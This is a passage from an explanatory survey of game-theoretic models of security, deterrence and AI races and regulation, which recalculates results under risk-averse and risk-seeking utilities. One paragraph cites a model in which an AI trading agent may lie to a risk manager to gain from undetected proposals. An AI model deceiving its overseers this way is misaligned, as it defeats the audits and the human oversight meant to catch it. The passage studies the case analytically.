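2. Find the targets that some risk-averse attacker might choose. Reduce the protection of all the others as far as possible without making them attractive.
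3. Add up the protection. If the available guards can provide it, try a higher r, and otherwise try a lower one.

Qian (2016), in *Handling Attacker's Preference in Security Domains*, illustrates the BeRRA algorithm with a game of three targets and one guard. To guarantee the guard a payoff of 0, BeRRA starts by protecting the targets with probabilities 0.4, 0.625 and 0.5. Risk-averse attackers would then all choose the target protected with probability 0.4, so BeRRA lowers the other two probabilities to 0.381 and 0.459. This still requires 1.24 guards, so BeRRA tries a lower payoff. BeRRA solved games with 50 targets in about two minutes, while a general-purpose solver needed about 15 minutes for games with three.

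Qian and colleagues compared the plans in games with 50 targets and random payoffs. Against the worst possible risk-averse attacker, the robust plan did best, followed by the interval method, the maximin plan and the standard plan. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the robust plan maximises what the test measures. The ranking was similar when the simulated attacker picked at random among the targets that some risk-averse attacker might choose, but real attackers are unlikely to choose that way.

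A more useful test, in Qian's dissertation, compares the two mistakes a defender can make about an attacker's attitude to risk. The defender lost only a little by using the robust plan against a risk-neutral attacker, but a great deal by using the standard plan against the worst-case risk-averse attacker. If real games resemble these random ones, a defender who is unsure of the attacker's attitude should plan for risk aversion.

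BeRRA also works for risk-seeking attackers if the slopes are required never to decrease. Qian extended it to attackers that are risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, as prospect theory suggests. The robust plan performed best in both cases. Two older methods, which assume one specific prospect-theory curve, did about as badly as the standard plan when the attacker's real curve was unknown. A defender therefore gains little by replacing the assumption of risk neutrality with another precise guess.

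### Zero-sum conflicts

Qian and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, the defender can ignore the attacker's attitude to risk when choosing a plan.

The proof starts with the target where, under a given plan, an attack would hurt the defender most on average. No attacker can do more average harm than this, whatever its attitude to risk. In a zero-sum game, this target also has the highest average payoff for the attacker, so a risk-neutral attacker would choose it. Risk-neutral attackers are among those the robust plan has to allow for, so the worst case over all risk-averse attackers is the same as the worst case over all targets, and the robust plan is the maximin plan. In zero-sum games the maximin plan is also the standard plan, so the standard plan is already robust. The same argument works for risk-seeking attackers.

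The two-target example becomes zero-sum if the defender's payoff from a successful attack is −1 at A and −2 at B. The standard plan still covers A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and the defender's expected payoff is now −0.2 whichever target the attacker chooses. A risk-averse attacker still chooses A, but this no longer makes the defender worse off.

The theorem concerns a defender that doesn't know the attacker's attitude to risk. Knowing that attitude can help the defender, even in a zero-sum game. Suppose the attacker has utility ln w and wealth 2. It will still choose A if the guard protects A with a probability just under 0.442, and the defender then gets about −0.12 instead of the −0.2 it gets from the standard plan. But if the attacker turns out to be risk-neutral, it attacks B and the defender gets −0.33, a loss the standard plan avoids.

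Real conflicts come closest to zero-sum when the attacker wants the harm itself, as in wartime sabotage or terrorism that aims to kill as many people as possible. A government that steals a rival's AI model to cancel the rival's lead is also fairly close, since its gain is roughly the lead that the rival loses. The two sides can measure their payoffs on different scales, as long as the attacker's gain is the same fraction of the defender's loss at every target.

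Theft for profit is usually further from zero-sum. A criminal who steals patient records can sell them for much less than the hospital loses, and the ratio varies by target. Punishment also moves a game away from zero-sum, because the defender doesn't gain what an imprisoned attacker loses. In the random games, the advantage of the robust plan shrank steadily as the two sides' payoffs became more opposed, so a defender in a nearly zero-sum conflict needs only a little robustness.

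Qian and colleagues motivate their model with counter-terrorism, citing studies that find terrorist groups to be risk-averse. But if such a group only wants to do the most damage, its attitude to risk matters less for the defender's plan than a thief's would. It matters more if the group prefers symbolic targets that the government values less.

### When both sides dislike risk

In the games so far, the attacker risks running into a guard. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, instead studies the risk that arises because neither side knows the state of the world at the time of the attack, such as where the valuable animals in a nature reserve will be. Both sides may dislike this uncertainty.

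His main measure is entropic utility. If X is a random payoff, its entropic utility is

−(1/θ)·ln(average of e^(−θX))

The positive number θ measures risk aversion. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary average, and a larger θ puts more weight on bad outcomes. The formula gives the certainty equivalent for an agent with utility −e^(−θw), whose risk premium doesn't depend on its wealth. A coin flip that pays 1 or nothing has an average payoff of 0.5. Its entropic utility is 0.38 if θ is 1, 0.28 if θ is 2 and 0.14 if θ is 5.

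An attacker with this kind of utility may strictly prefer to randomise. One of Sinha's examples fits a poacher choosing between two clearings when the herd is equally likely to be at each. Going to one clearing gives a payoff of 0.75 if the herd is there and 0.25 if it isn't, which is worth 0.37 in Sinha's model when θ is 5. If the poacher goes to each clearing with probability one half, the average payoff is 0.5 wherever the herd is, and this is worth the full 0.5 in the model.

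This depends on how the model treats chance. Sinha averages over the attacker's and the defender's randomising before applying the utility function, so only uncertainty about the herd counts as risk. Under ordinary expected utility, a poacher who tosses a coin to choose a clearing still ends up with 0.75 or 0.25, and gains nothing from the coin. The model therefore describes a gang that splits its hunters between the clearings better than it describes a single poacher. Averaging over the defender's randomising also leaves out the attacker's aversion to the risk of meeting a patrol.

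The defender's problem is harder to solve when the attacker can randomise. In the standard game, a computer can solve it by going through the attacker's possible targets one at a time. Here the attacker's best response can be any mixture of targets, and it changes with the defender's plan. Sinha proves that finding even an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard, so no known method can solve all large games in a manageable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

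The proof translates a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the game, the defender's probabilities represent a division of the points, the attacker's response measures how many links run between the groups, and the defender's payoff rises with that number. A method for finding nearly optimal plans would therefore solve the network problem too. However, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the constants in the proof only cover errors of up to about 0.000025. The result doesn't rule out a fast method that comes within 1% of the best plan, which would be good enough for most defenders.

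### The wildlife test

Sinha tried the model on 1,592 locations from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, recorded by the GPS collars of four elephants between 2003 and 2007. Clustering the locations gave ten targets, which two patrols had to protect. The attacker's payoffs start from the black-market price of a pair of tusks, $2,350, and rise with how easily a poacher could escape from the target. The defender's payoffs start from $22,966, an estimate of the yearly tourism revenue from one living elephant. The game isn't zero-sum, because ease of escape affects only the poacher's payoffs.

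A risk-neutral attacker always attacked a single target. As attackers became more risk-averse, they spread their attacks so that they would gain something wherever the elephants were. The table shows how likely the attacker is to attack its most likely target. A simple patrol covers one target, while a flexible patrol can visit several, and the flexible patrols together can cover up to seven.

| Attacker's θ | Simple patrols | Flexible patrols |
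|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

With simple patrols, the defender responded by concentrating on the places elephants visited most, especially four targets that account for 61% of the recorded locations. The defender's own risk aversion changed the size of this shift but not its direction.

Sinha then calculated plans from the earliest 70% of the locations and tested them on the rest. With simple patrols, plans that accounted for risk aversion did clearly better for the defender than risk-neutral plans, especially when the attacker's θ was 5. With flexible patrols the gain was close to zero, because patrols that can reach most of the targets depend less on predicting where the attacker will go. Accounting for risk aversion caused no real loss in either case. A defender with few, inflexible resources therefore has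 the most reason to account for the attacker's attitude to risk.

This test used real data on elephants, but Sinha simulated the poachers and had them follow the entropic formula exactly. The gains therefore show what a defender could achieve if poachers behaved this way, not whether they do. In the model, protection cuts a poacher's gain by 80%, but running into a patrol carries no further penalty, so the test doesn't show how a poacher would weigh the prospect of arrest.

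### Deterrence and diversion

In all these models, the attacker has to attack something, so protection can only divert the attack. A good plan diverts it to where it does the least harm. Real attackers can also choose not to attack, and this changes the role of risk aversion.

Suppose staying at home has a payoff of 0 in the original two-target example. Under the standard plan, an attacker with utility ln w stays at home if its wealth is below about 2.6. Richer attackers with the same utility function choose A, which is the worst outcome for the defender. The same plan can therefore either completely deter a risk-averse attacker or lead it to choose A, depending on its wealth.

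The robust plan can invite attacks that the standard plan would deter. It protects B less, which raises the average value of attacking B from 0.2 to 0.5. An attacker with wealth 2.3 does not attack under the standard plan but attacks B under the robust one. A defender should therefore check whether its attackers can choose not to attack before it adopts a plan that assumes they must.

Diversion is a particular problem when each target has its own defender. Suppose a thief can gain 10 from either of two AI developers and loses 10 if the attack fails. Attacks fail 40% of the time at the first developer and 30% of the time at the second, so a risk-neutral thief chooses the second. If the second developer then raises its failure rate for attacks to 45%, the thief switches to the first. The second developer is no longer the target, but the thief's chance of success has only fallen from 70% to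 60%.

To stop the thief, both developers have to make attacking not worthwhile. A thief with wealth 100 faces the same gamble as in the running example, so the probability that an attack fails has to reach 0.475 if the thief's utility is ln w, 0.5 if it is w, or 0.525 if it is w². A common security standard of 0.48 would deter the risk-averse thief, but the risk-neutral and risk-seeking thieves would keep attacking. A developer that monitors only its own systems can't tell whether the thief has given up or moved on to the other developer, because the attacks on it stop in both cases.

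### Many cheap attempts

The size of each attack also affects how much an attacker's attitude to risk matters. Suppose an attacker with wealth 100 can make either one attack that wins or loses 50, or 100 independent attacks that each win or lose 0.5, so that the total at stake is the same. The table gives the highest probability of failure at which each attacker would go ahead.

| Utility | One attempt for 50 | 100 attempts for 0.5 each |
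|---|---|---|
| ln w | 0.369 | 0.499 |
| w | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| w² | 0.625 | 0.501 |

Risk-neutral, risk-averse and risk-seeking attackers behave very differently when they make one large attempt, but all three act almost as if they were risk-neutral when they make many small ones, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Examples are attackers that send thousands of phishing emails or use software to try thousands of stolen passwords. If an attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails, its attitude to risk doesn't affect whether it attacks.

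Repeating an attack doesn't by itself make the attacker's attitude to risk irrelevant. A hundred attacks that each stake 50 carry more total risk than one. The attempts also have to be independent, which they often aren't. If a single software update would block every attempt, they succeed or fail together. And if each attempt carries a 1% chance of leading the police to the attacker, 100 attempts carry a 63% chance. The attacker's attitude to risk then matters again, because the series as a whole puts its freedom at serious risk.

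This casts some doubt on the wildlife result. Qian describes poaching as a crime that the same people commit often. A gang that hunts every week doesn't need to spread its hunters over ten places to avoid coming home with nothing, because its good and bad weeks average out. It would do better to concentrate on the best target, as Sinha's risk-neutral attacker does. Risk aversion would matter more if the elephants stayed in one area for a whole season, since one wrong guess would then spoil many trips.

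Frequent attacks also let the defender learn. In Qian's dissertation, a defender facing frequent attacks, such as poaching, estimates the attacker's preferences from the attacker's past choices, while a defender facing rare attacks, such as terrorism, uses the robust plan because it has no record to learn from. The estimated preferences already combine the value the attacker places on each target with its attitude to risk, so the defender doesn't have to separate the two. But patrols only find out about attacks in the places they visit, so they have to spend some time in areas they know little about. Otherwise, they will keep guarding the places where they happened to catch someone before.

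Researchers who model attacks involving AI don't always check whether risk neutrality suits the case. Bańka and Chudziak, for example, assume it for their software trader, which may lie to a risk manager. This is reasonable if the trader makes thousands of small proposals and the audits are independent. But if the operator would shut the trader down after one exposed lie, each lie risks all its future gains, and the modeller would have to justify the assumption. The same distinction applies to theft from an AI developer. An outsider with automated tools can try thousands of small break-ins, but an employee who copies a model's weights probably gets one attempt and risks prison.

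## Models of AI races and regulation

An AI developer that skips safety tests may finish a new system before its rivals, and the value of that lead depends on how careful the rivals are. Most models of these races compare average payoffs, as the basic model of compliance does, but in some the payoffs implicitly include an attitude to risk.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

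In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

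s = μ/(e·n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

The payoffs in this model are utilities, so it doesn't assume risk neutrality unless a modeller fills them in with sums of money. Suppose second place is worth half as much money as first, and a disaster leaves a team with nothing. A risk-neutral team has an enmity of 0.5. For a team whose utility from x in money is √x, second place is worth 71% as much as first, so its enmity is only 0.29. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 0.5.

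| Utility | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-averse) | 0.29 | 15% | 66% |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 50% | 80% |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 0.75 | 67% | 87% |

The danger therefore depends heavily on attitude to risk, but adding teams increases it in every row. Five risk-averse teams are about as dangerous as two risk-seeking ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends Armstrong's model to different market structures. It finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The corresponding result in Armstrong's formula, at least, doesn't require teams to be risk-neutral.

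If the team in second place gets nothing, enmity is 1 for all three kinds of team and they choose the same safety level. Each team then gets either the whole prize or nothing, so it maximises its chance of winning, whatever the shape of its utility function.

### Races with social learning

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that copy whichever strategy seems to earn more. Two developers race through W rounds of work for a prize B. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p_r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers that finish together share the prize. If the prize is much larger than the income from each round and the cost of safety, each developer's payoff per round, in units of B/W, is roughly as follows:

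| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | s with probability 1 − p_r, otherwise 0 | s/2 with probability 1 − p_r, otherwise 0 |

The factor s appears because an unsafe developer finishes in fewer rounds, which gives it a larger prize per round. Developers do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)·s/2. This means

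p_r > 1 − 1/s

Social learning, however, favours the strategy that does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant, a term that has nothing to do with attitudes to risk. Safety is risk-dominant when 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p_r)(s + s/2), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds for p_r are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but they learn to act unsafely. In their simulations, unsafe developers took over when p_r was 0.6, and safe developers took over when it was 0.9.

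Han and colleagues use average payoffs. The following recalculation, which is not in their paper, gives each developer a utility of x^a from a payoff x. The developer is risk-averse if a is below 1 and risk-seeking if a is above 1. The first condition becomes (1/2)^a > (1 − p_r)(s/2)^a, and the second becomes (1/2)^a > (1 − p_r)[s^a + (s/2)^a]. Solving them gives thresholds of

1 − s^(−a) and 1 − 1/(s^a·(2^a + 1))

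For s = 1.5, these are:

| Utility | Safety is collectively better above | Social learning favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| x^0.5 (risk-averse) | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Every row has a dilemma zone, so the zone exists whether or not developers are risk-neutral, but its position depends on their attitude to risk. If the chance of a setback is 0.7, risk-averse developers learn to be safe but risk-neutral ones don't. If it is 0.85, only risk-seeking developers stay unsafe.

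The recalculation keeps the assumption of a very large prize, applies utility to each developer's final payoff, and assumes that developers who finish together share the prize. If they drew lots for it instead, the first column would stay the same, but the second would become 0.73, 0.78 and 0.85, because a risk-averse developer prefers a guaranteed half of the prize to an even chance of all of it.

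It also assumes that the developer owns nothing outside the race. If a developer with utility x^0.5 had other wealth worth ten times the prize, its thresholds would be 0.33 and 0.77, almost the same as a risk-neutral developer's. Attitude to risk therefore matters much more for a start-up that has staked everything on one race than for a large company with other businesses.

The first threshold is based only on the developers' own welfare. An unsafe developer can lose no more than its own payoff, as under limited liability, and the basic model leaves out harm to the public. A regulator may judge the race by average payoffs even if the developers don't. The zone that needs regulation would then run from 0.33 to 0.66 if developers are risk-averse, and from 0.33 to 0.91 if they are risk-seeking.

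When the prize is very distant, the income from each round matters more. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if nobody monitors them. Risk-neutral developers are then collectively better off working unsafely if p_r is below 0.5. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. That advice depends on the developers' attitude to risk, because the limit falls to 0.29 for risk-averse developers with utility x^0.5 and rises to 0.75 for risk-seeking ones with utility x².

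Attitude to risk hardly changes the effect of monitoring penalties in a long race, because a developer that is caught in one round loses only that round's income. Good and bad luck average out over many rounds, as they do for an attacker that makes many small attempts.

### Sanctions and over-regulation

Han's group later studied safe developers that punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers somewhat. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) shows that a strong enough sanction makes developers learn to be safe throughout the dilemma zone. If the sanction stops both developers whenever a safe one meets an unsafe one, neither can win the prize. Only the payoffs from meeting a developer of the same type then matter, and the threshold for learning to be safe falls to 1 − 1/s, the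 point at which safety becomes collectively better.

With utility x^a, the threshold falls to 1 − s^(−a) for the same reason. Strong sanctions therefore make developers do what they collectively prefer, whatever their attitude to risk, but this may be less safe than a regulator wants. For example, if p_r is 0.5 and s is 1.5, a regulator that looks at average payoffs prefers safety, but risk-seeking developers remain unsafe even under these sanctions.

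Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, point out that sanctions can also lower developers' welfare. Below 1 − 1/s, fast, unsafe work gives developers the highest average payoff, so punishing it is over-regulation. They propose letting developers promise each other to work safely and punishing only those who break the promise. In their simulations, this avoids over-regulation and produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone.

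Whether a ban on unsafe work is over-regulation depends on developers' attitude to risk. At p_r = 0.25, the ban is excessive in a risk-neutral model, but developers with utility x^0.5 would all be better off under it. This favours voluntary commitments, which don't require the regulator to know the developers' attitude to risk, s or p_r. However, developers decide whether to commit based on their own payoffs. If a setback would also hurt the public, a developer that refuses to commit may be imposing a risk that no one else has accepted.

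### Why a laggard gambles

In both models, each developer chooses how much risk to take for the sake of speed. A developer that has fallen behind has a further reason to take risks, because it can win the race only with an unusually good result.

Suppose a developer expects to finish 10 points behind the leader in a final test of capability. The difference between their scores is normally distributed, and the laggard's choice of research methods determines the standard deviation. The laggard wins 2% of the time with a standard deviation of 5, 16% with 10, and 31% with 20. Even if the most variable method lowered its average score by 4 points, the laggard would still win 24% of the time, far more than with the most predictable one. The leader, by contrast, prefers predictable methods.

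The laggard need not be risk-seeking to behave this way. In a winner-take-all race, its payoff is the same whether it loses narrowly or badly. A bad result therefore leaves it no worse off, while a good one may win the prize. Risk aversion doesn't deter it either, because there are only two outcomes and any developer prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Risk aversion can deter a laggard from gambling if the gamble could leave it worse off than finishing second. Suppose a laggard worth 100 can work carefully, finish second and stay at 100. If it works recklessly, it has a 30% chance of gaining 50 and a 70% chance of an accident that loses it 20. The average outcome is 101, so a risk-neutral laggard gambles. If its utility is ln w, where w is its final worth, the gamble is only as good as a certain 96.6, so this risk-averse laggard declines. If its utility is w², the gamble is as good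 as a certain 106, so this risk-seeking laggard gambles.

The risk of a disaster that would hurt every competitor can restrain laggards too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players in which falling behind led to unsafe development.

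The second team's attitude to risk can also affect how careful the leader is, and even a cautious leader may have to cut safety if its rival is risk-seeking. In Armstrong's model, when all teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)·s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and second place worth half as much money as first, the leader's safety is 0.68 if the second team is risk-averse, 0.4 if it is risk-neutral and 0.27 if it is risk-seeking.

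One remedy is to make the prize less unequal. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study an agreement under which the winner gives a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. If e_wc measures how much less a firm values the donations than its own success, the agreement multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_wc)

With τ = 0.5 and e_wc = 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.28. In the earlier race between two risk-neutral teams, this would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%.

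The model assumes risk neutrality here, because its formula treats half the prize as worth half as much as the whole. A winner with utility √x would lose only 29% of its utility if it kept half the prize, so the agreement would change its incentives by a different amount. The agreement would still reduce the gain from finishing first, which is the basic reason for having it.

### When to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide how far to push a technology before stopping. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster can wipe out both firms as long as either keeps developing. If both stop, they keep their current profits and face no further risk. Fudenberg and Koh describe competition as a source of excessive risk-taking "even with risk-neutral, patient agents".

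They find a limit beyond which neither firm goes if each can immediately see the other stop. The firms reach it when

proportional growth in profit from continuing = rate of disaster

where a firm works out the growth as if its rival's technology stood still. Suppose the firms share a fixed market in proportion to their technology, which improves by one unit a year, and the risk of disaster is 5% a year. After t years, the growth in profit is 1/(2t), which equals 5% after 10 years. The race can therefore last for up to 10 years, with a 39% chance of disaster by then. A monopolist would gain nothing by continuing, because it already has the whole market.

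If the firms' utility from each year's profit is that profit raised to the power a, the left side of the rule is multiplied by a. The limit on the length of the race falls to 5 years for risk-averse firms with a = 0.5 and rises to 20 years for risk-seeking firms with a = 2. The chance of disaster by then is 22% for the risk-averse firms and 63% for the risk-seeking ones. Competition makes firms go further than a monopolist whether they are risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

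Risk aversion helps less when firms cannot see each other stop. If a rival keeps going because it learns too slowly that a firm has stopped, the firm loses market share and still faces the same disaster, so it would rather continue whatever its attitude to risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that if detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each firm strongly suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. A rival with an extreme taste for risk would cause much the same problem.

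Gan models a race between three AI companies that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies reach the end in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

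We can therefore infer little about attitudes to risk from these figures. If the companies were risk-averse, Gan could still reproduce the 18 months by assuming fiercer competition. The 69 months would probably change little. Under a common rule, speed doesn't affect each company's chance of winning the prize, and a catastrophe leaves every company with nothing. A different utility function then only multiplies the value of surviving by a constant, so the best common speed stays the same if the companies discount utility at the same rate.

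Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord puts no limit on speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race. This holds as long as a company still gains by arriving earlier, so it doesn't depend on risk neutrality. Safety work alone can reduce the danger, but much less than a slower pace can. If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%.

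### Races between countries

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines races between states to adopt a dangerous military technology. It finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In Armstrong's model this corresponds to a low μ, because giving up a unit of safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Safety falls as μ falls for any enmity above zero, so the effect doesn't require risk-neutral states.

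Their result about information is more delicate. A state that learns how capable its rival is may discover that the two are far apart and compete less, but it may also discover that they are close. Which effect is larger can depend on attitudes to risk. In Armstrong's model, suppose two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.8, and second place is again worth half as much money as first. The chance of disaster is then:

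| Utility | Each team knows only its own capability | Each team knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-averse) | 17% | 15% |
| x (risk-neutral) | 23% | 25% |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 32% | 36% |

Sharing information makes the race slightly safer if the teams are risk-averse and more dangerous if they are not. A risk-averse team that trails by even a moderate distance has little reason to compete, so the leader can be more careful. The differences are small, but a government that used a risk-neutral model to decide whether to reveal its capabilities could make the wrong choice.

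*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each country in its model either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose a country is certain to win if it races, and that victory is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. A risk-neutral country would prefer a pause worth more than 0.85. A risk-averse country with utility √x would accept a pause worth 0.72, while a risk-seeking country with utility x² would insist on 0.92. Risk aversion therefore widens the range of agreements that a leading country would accept.

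Risk aversion doesn't make a country willing to pause alone. If its rival keeps racing, the country still risks a catastrophe and may also lose the race, so pausing is not safe.

### Audits and the incentives of regulators

Governments can also try to change the race through audits. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to Han's race model. Governments license these regulators, and AI companies have to hire one. A regulator can pay for good tests, which detect unsafe work with some probability, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see which option the regulator chose before they decide how safe to be.

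The detection rate that tests must reach depends strongly on the companies' attitude to risk. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, has a 60% chance of a setback, and stops completely if the regulator detects it. If companies have utility x^a, this version of the model gives the detection rate above which they learn to be safe.

| Utility | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| x^0.5 (risk-averse) | 8% |
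| x (risk-neutral) | 24% |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 49% |

A regulator that planned for risk-neutral companies would therefore put three times as much effort into detection as it needed to deter risk-averse ones, if effort is proportional to the detection rate. It would also fail to deter risk-seeking ones. The figures again assume that a company owns nothing outside the race, so the differences would be smaller for a diversified company.

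Bova and colleagues' main recommendation is that a government pay regulators at all times, except when it finds that they missed unsafe work they should have caught. If the government instead paid a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a regulator whose tests made every company safe would catch no one and couldn't recover what the tests cost.

The objection to bounties doesn't depend on risk neutrality. Once the companies are safe, a regulator with good tests is certain to earn no bounties, which is unattractive whatever its attitude to risk. The size of the recommended payment depends only slightly on attitude to risk. If good tests cost 1 and the government discovers half of all missed violations, a risk-neutral regulator buys the tests when the payment is above 2. For a regulator with wealth w of 10, the payment must exceed about 1.9 if it is risk-averse with utility ln w, and about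 2.1 if it is risk-seeking with utility w².

Audits can also lead companies to look safe without doing much safety work. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that sells an AI system to an organisation that will find it hard to switch to a different system. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to reduce the harm it might cause. The vendor's expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of harm and by a measure of how likely anyone is to find evidence.

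In one model, the vendor makes the system just auditable enough to meet the buyer's minimum requirement. This result doesn't depend on the vendor being risk-neutral. More auditability would cost the vendor money and make a penalty more likely, so any vendor that prefers more money to less would stop at the minimum.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the best level of harm reduction for society is 0.60, but a vendor whose customer is locked in chooses 0.23 if there are no independent audits. Making it easier to switch raises this to 0.33, and adding independent audits as well raises it to 0.60. In this calculation, doubling the penalty and halving the chance of finding evidence, or the reverse, changes nothing. As Becker's theorem implies, that is true only for a risk-neutral vendor. Extra harm reduction is also self-protection, so a more risk-averse vendor wouldn't necessarily choose more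 of it.

Few models of AI regulation allow firms to have different attitudes to risk. Fudenberg and Koh mention one by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), which studies how to regulate several AI firms with different levels of risk aversion but leaves out competition between them.

Some conclusions about regulation don't involve risk. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, one company builds a general-purpose model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and both know exactly what they will earn. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

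For example, suppose the two companies share revenue equally, each earns 1 for every unit of final safety, and adding x units of safety costs the company that adds them x². Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the product's safety is 1. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.8. If the general-purpose developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.8, which still leaves it a profit of 0.16. The developer then earns 0.8 instead of 0.75, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

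Neither company faces a gamble, so the result is the same for risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking companies. This result assumes that the specialist always obeys the rule. If the specialist could break the rule and might not be caught, it would face the same gamble as the developer in the basic model, and the general-purpose developer could no longer rely on it to supply the missing safety.

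## Experiments on penalties and rule-breaking

Becker inferred offenders' attitude to risk from how they respond to punishment. An experimenter can measure that attitude directly, set the probability and size of the fine, and test whether risk-averse people respond more to larger fines and risk-seeking people more to likelier ones.

### Certainty against severity in the laboratory

Early results conflicted. Block and Gerety (1987), in *Deterring Collusion*, describe two simulations of tax evasion with students. In the 1978 simulation, large fines worked better than frequent audits, but in the 1982 simulation, the probability of punishment mattered more. The students were competing for shares of a small prize, so they had little reason to think hard.

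Block and Gerety recruited 24 students at the University of Arizona and paid them an average of about $65 each, a quarter of their usual monthly income. The students formed six groups of sellers, and in each round the seller with the lowest price won a contract. The sellers could talk before bidding, which let them agree to keep the price up. If the winning price was above cost, a draw from a bingo cage decided whether the group had to pay a penalty.

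A successful cartel made $2.50 a round. When collusion was profitable on average, the groups colluded in about 97% of rounds, and when it lost money on average they colluded in about 2%. That is close to what risk-neutral sellers would do. Attitude to risk showed up only where collusion broke even on average:

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Rounds with collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | 10% |
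| 25% | $10 | 54% |
| 50% | $5 | 70% |

Rarer, heavier penalties deterred the groups more, as expected if people are risk-averse. But a risk-averse group should turn down every break-even gamble, and these groups accepted nearly half of them. They may have been slightly risk-averse but also enjoyed beating the auction. A group started these sessions with about $70 of earnings. With logarithmic utility, its risk premium would be about 50 cents in the top row, 14 cents in the middle row and 4 cents in the bottom row. If the group valued the fun of colluding at 14 cents, it would refuse the top gamble, be indifferent to the middle one and take the bottom one. Attitude to risk would then matter only in a narrow band around the break-even point, as in the basic model.

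The students may not resemble people who break the law for a living. *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions* (Block and Gerety, 1995) compared students with prisoners. Students responded more to the severity of a penalty, and prisoners much more to its certainty. The prisoners were just as able to work out what was in their financial interest. They took risks much as the students did when a gamble involved only gains, but gambled more when they could lose money.

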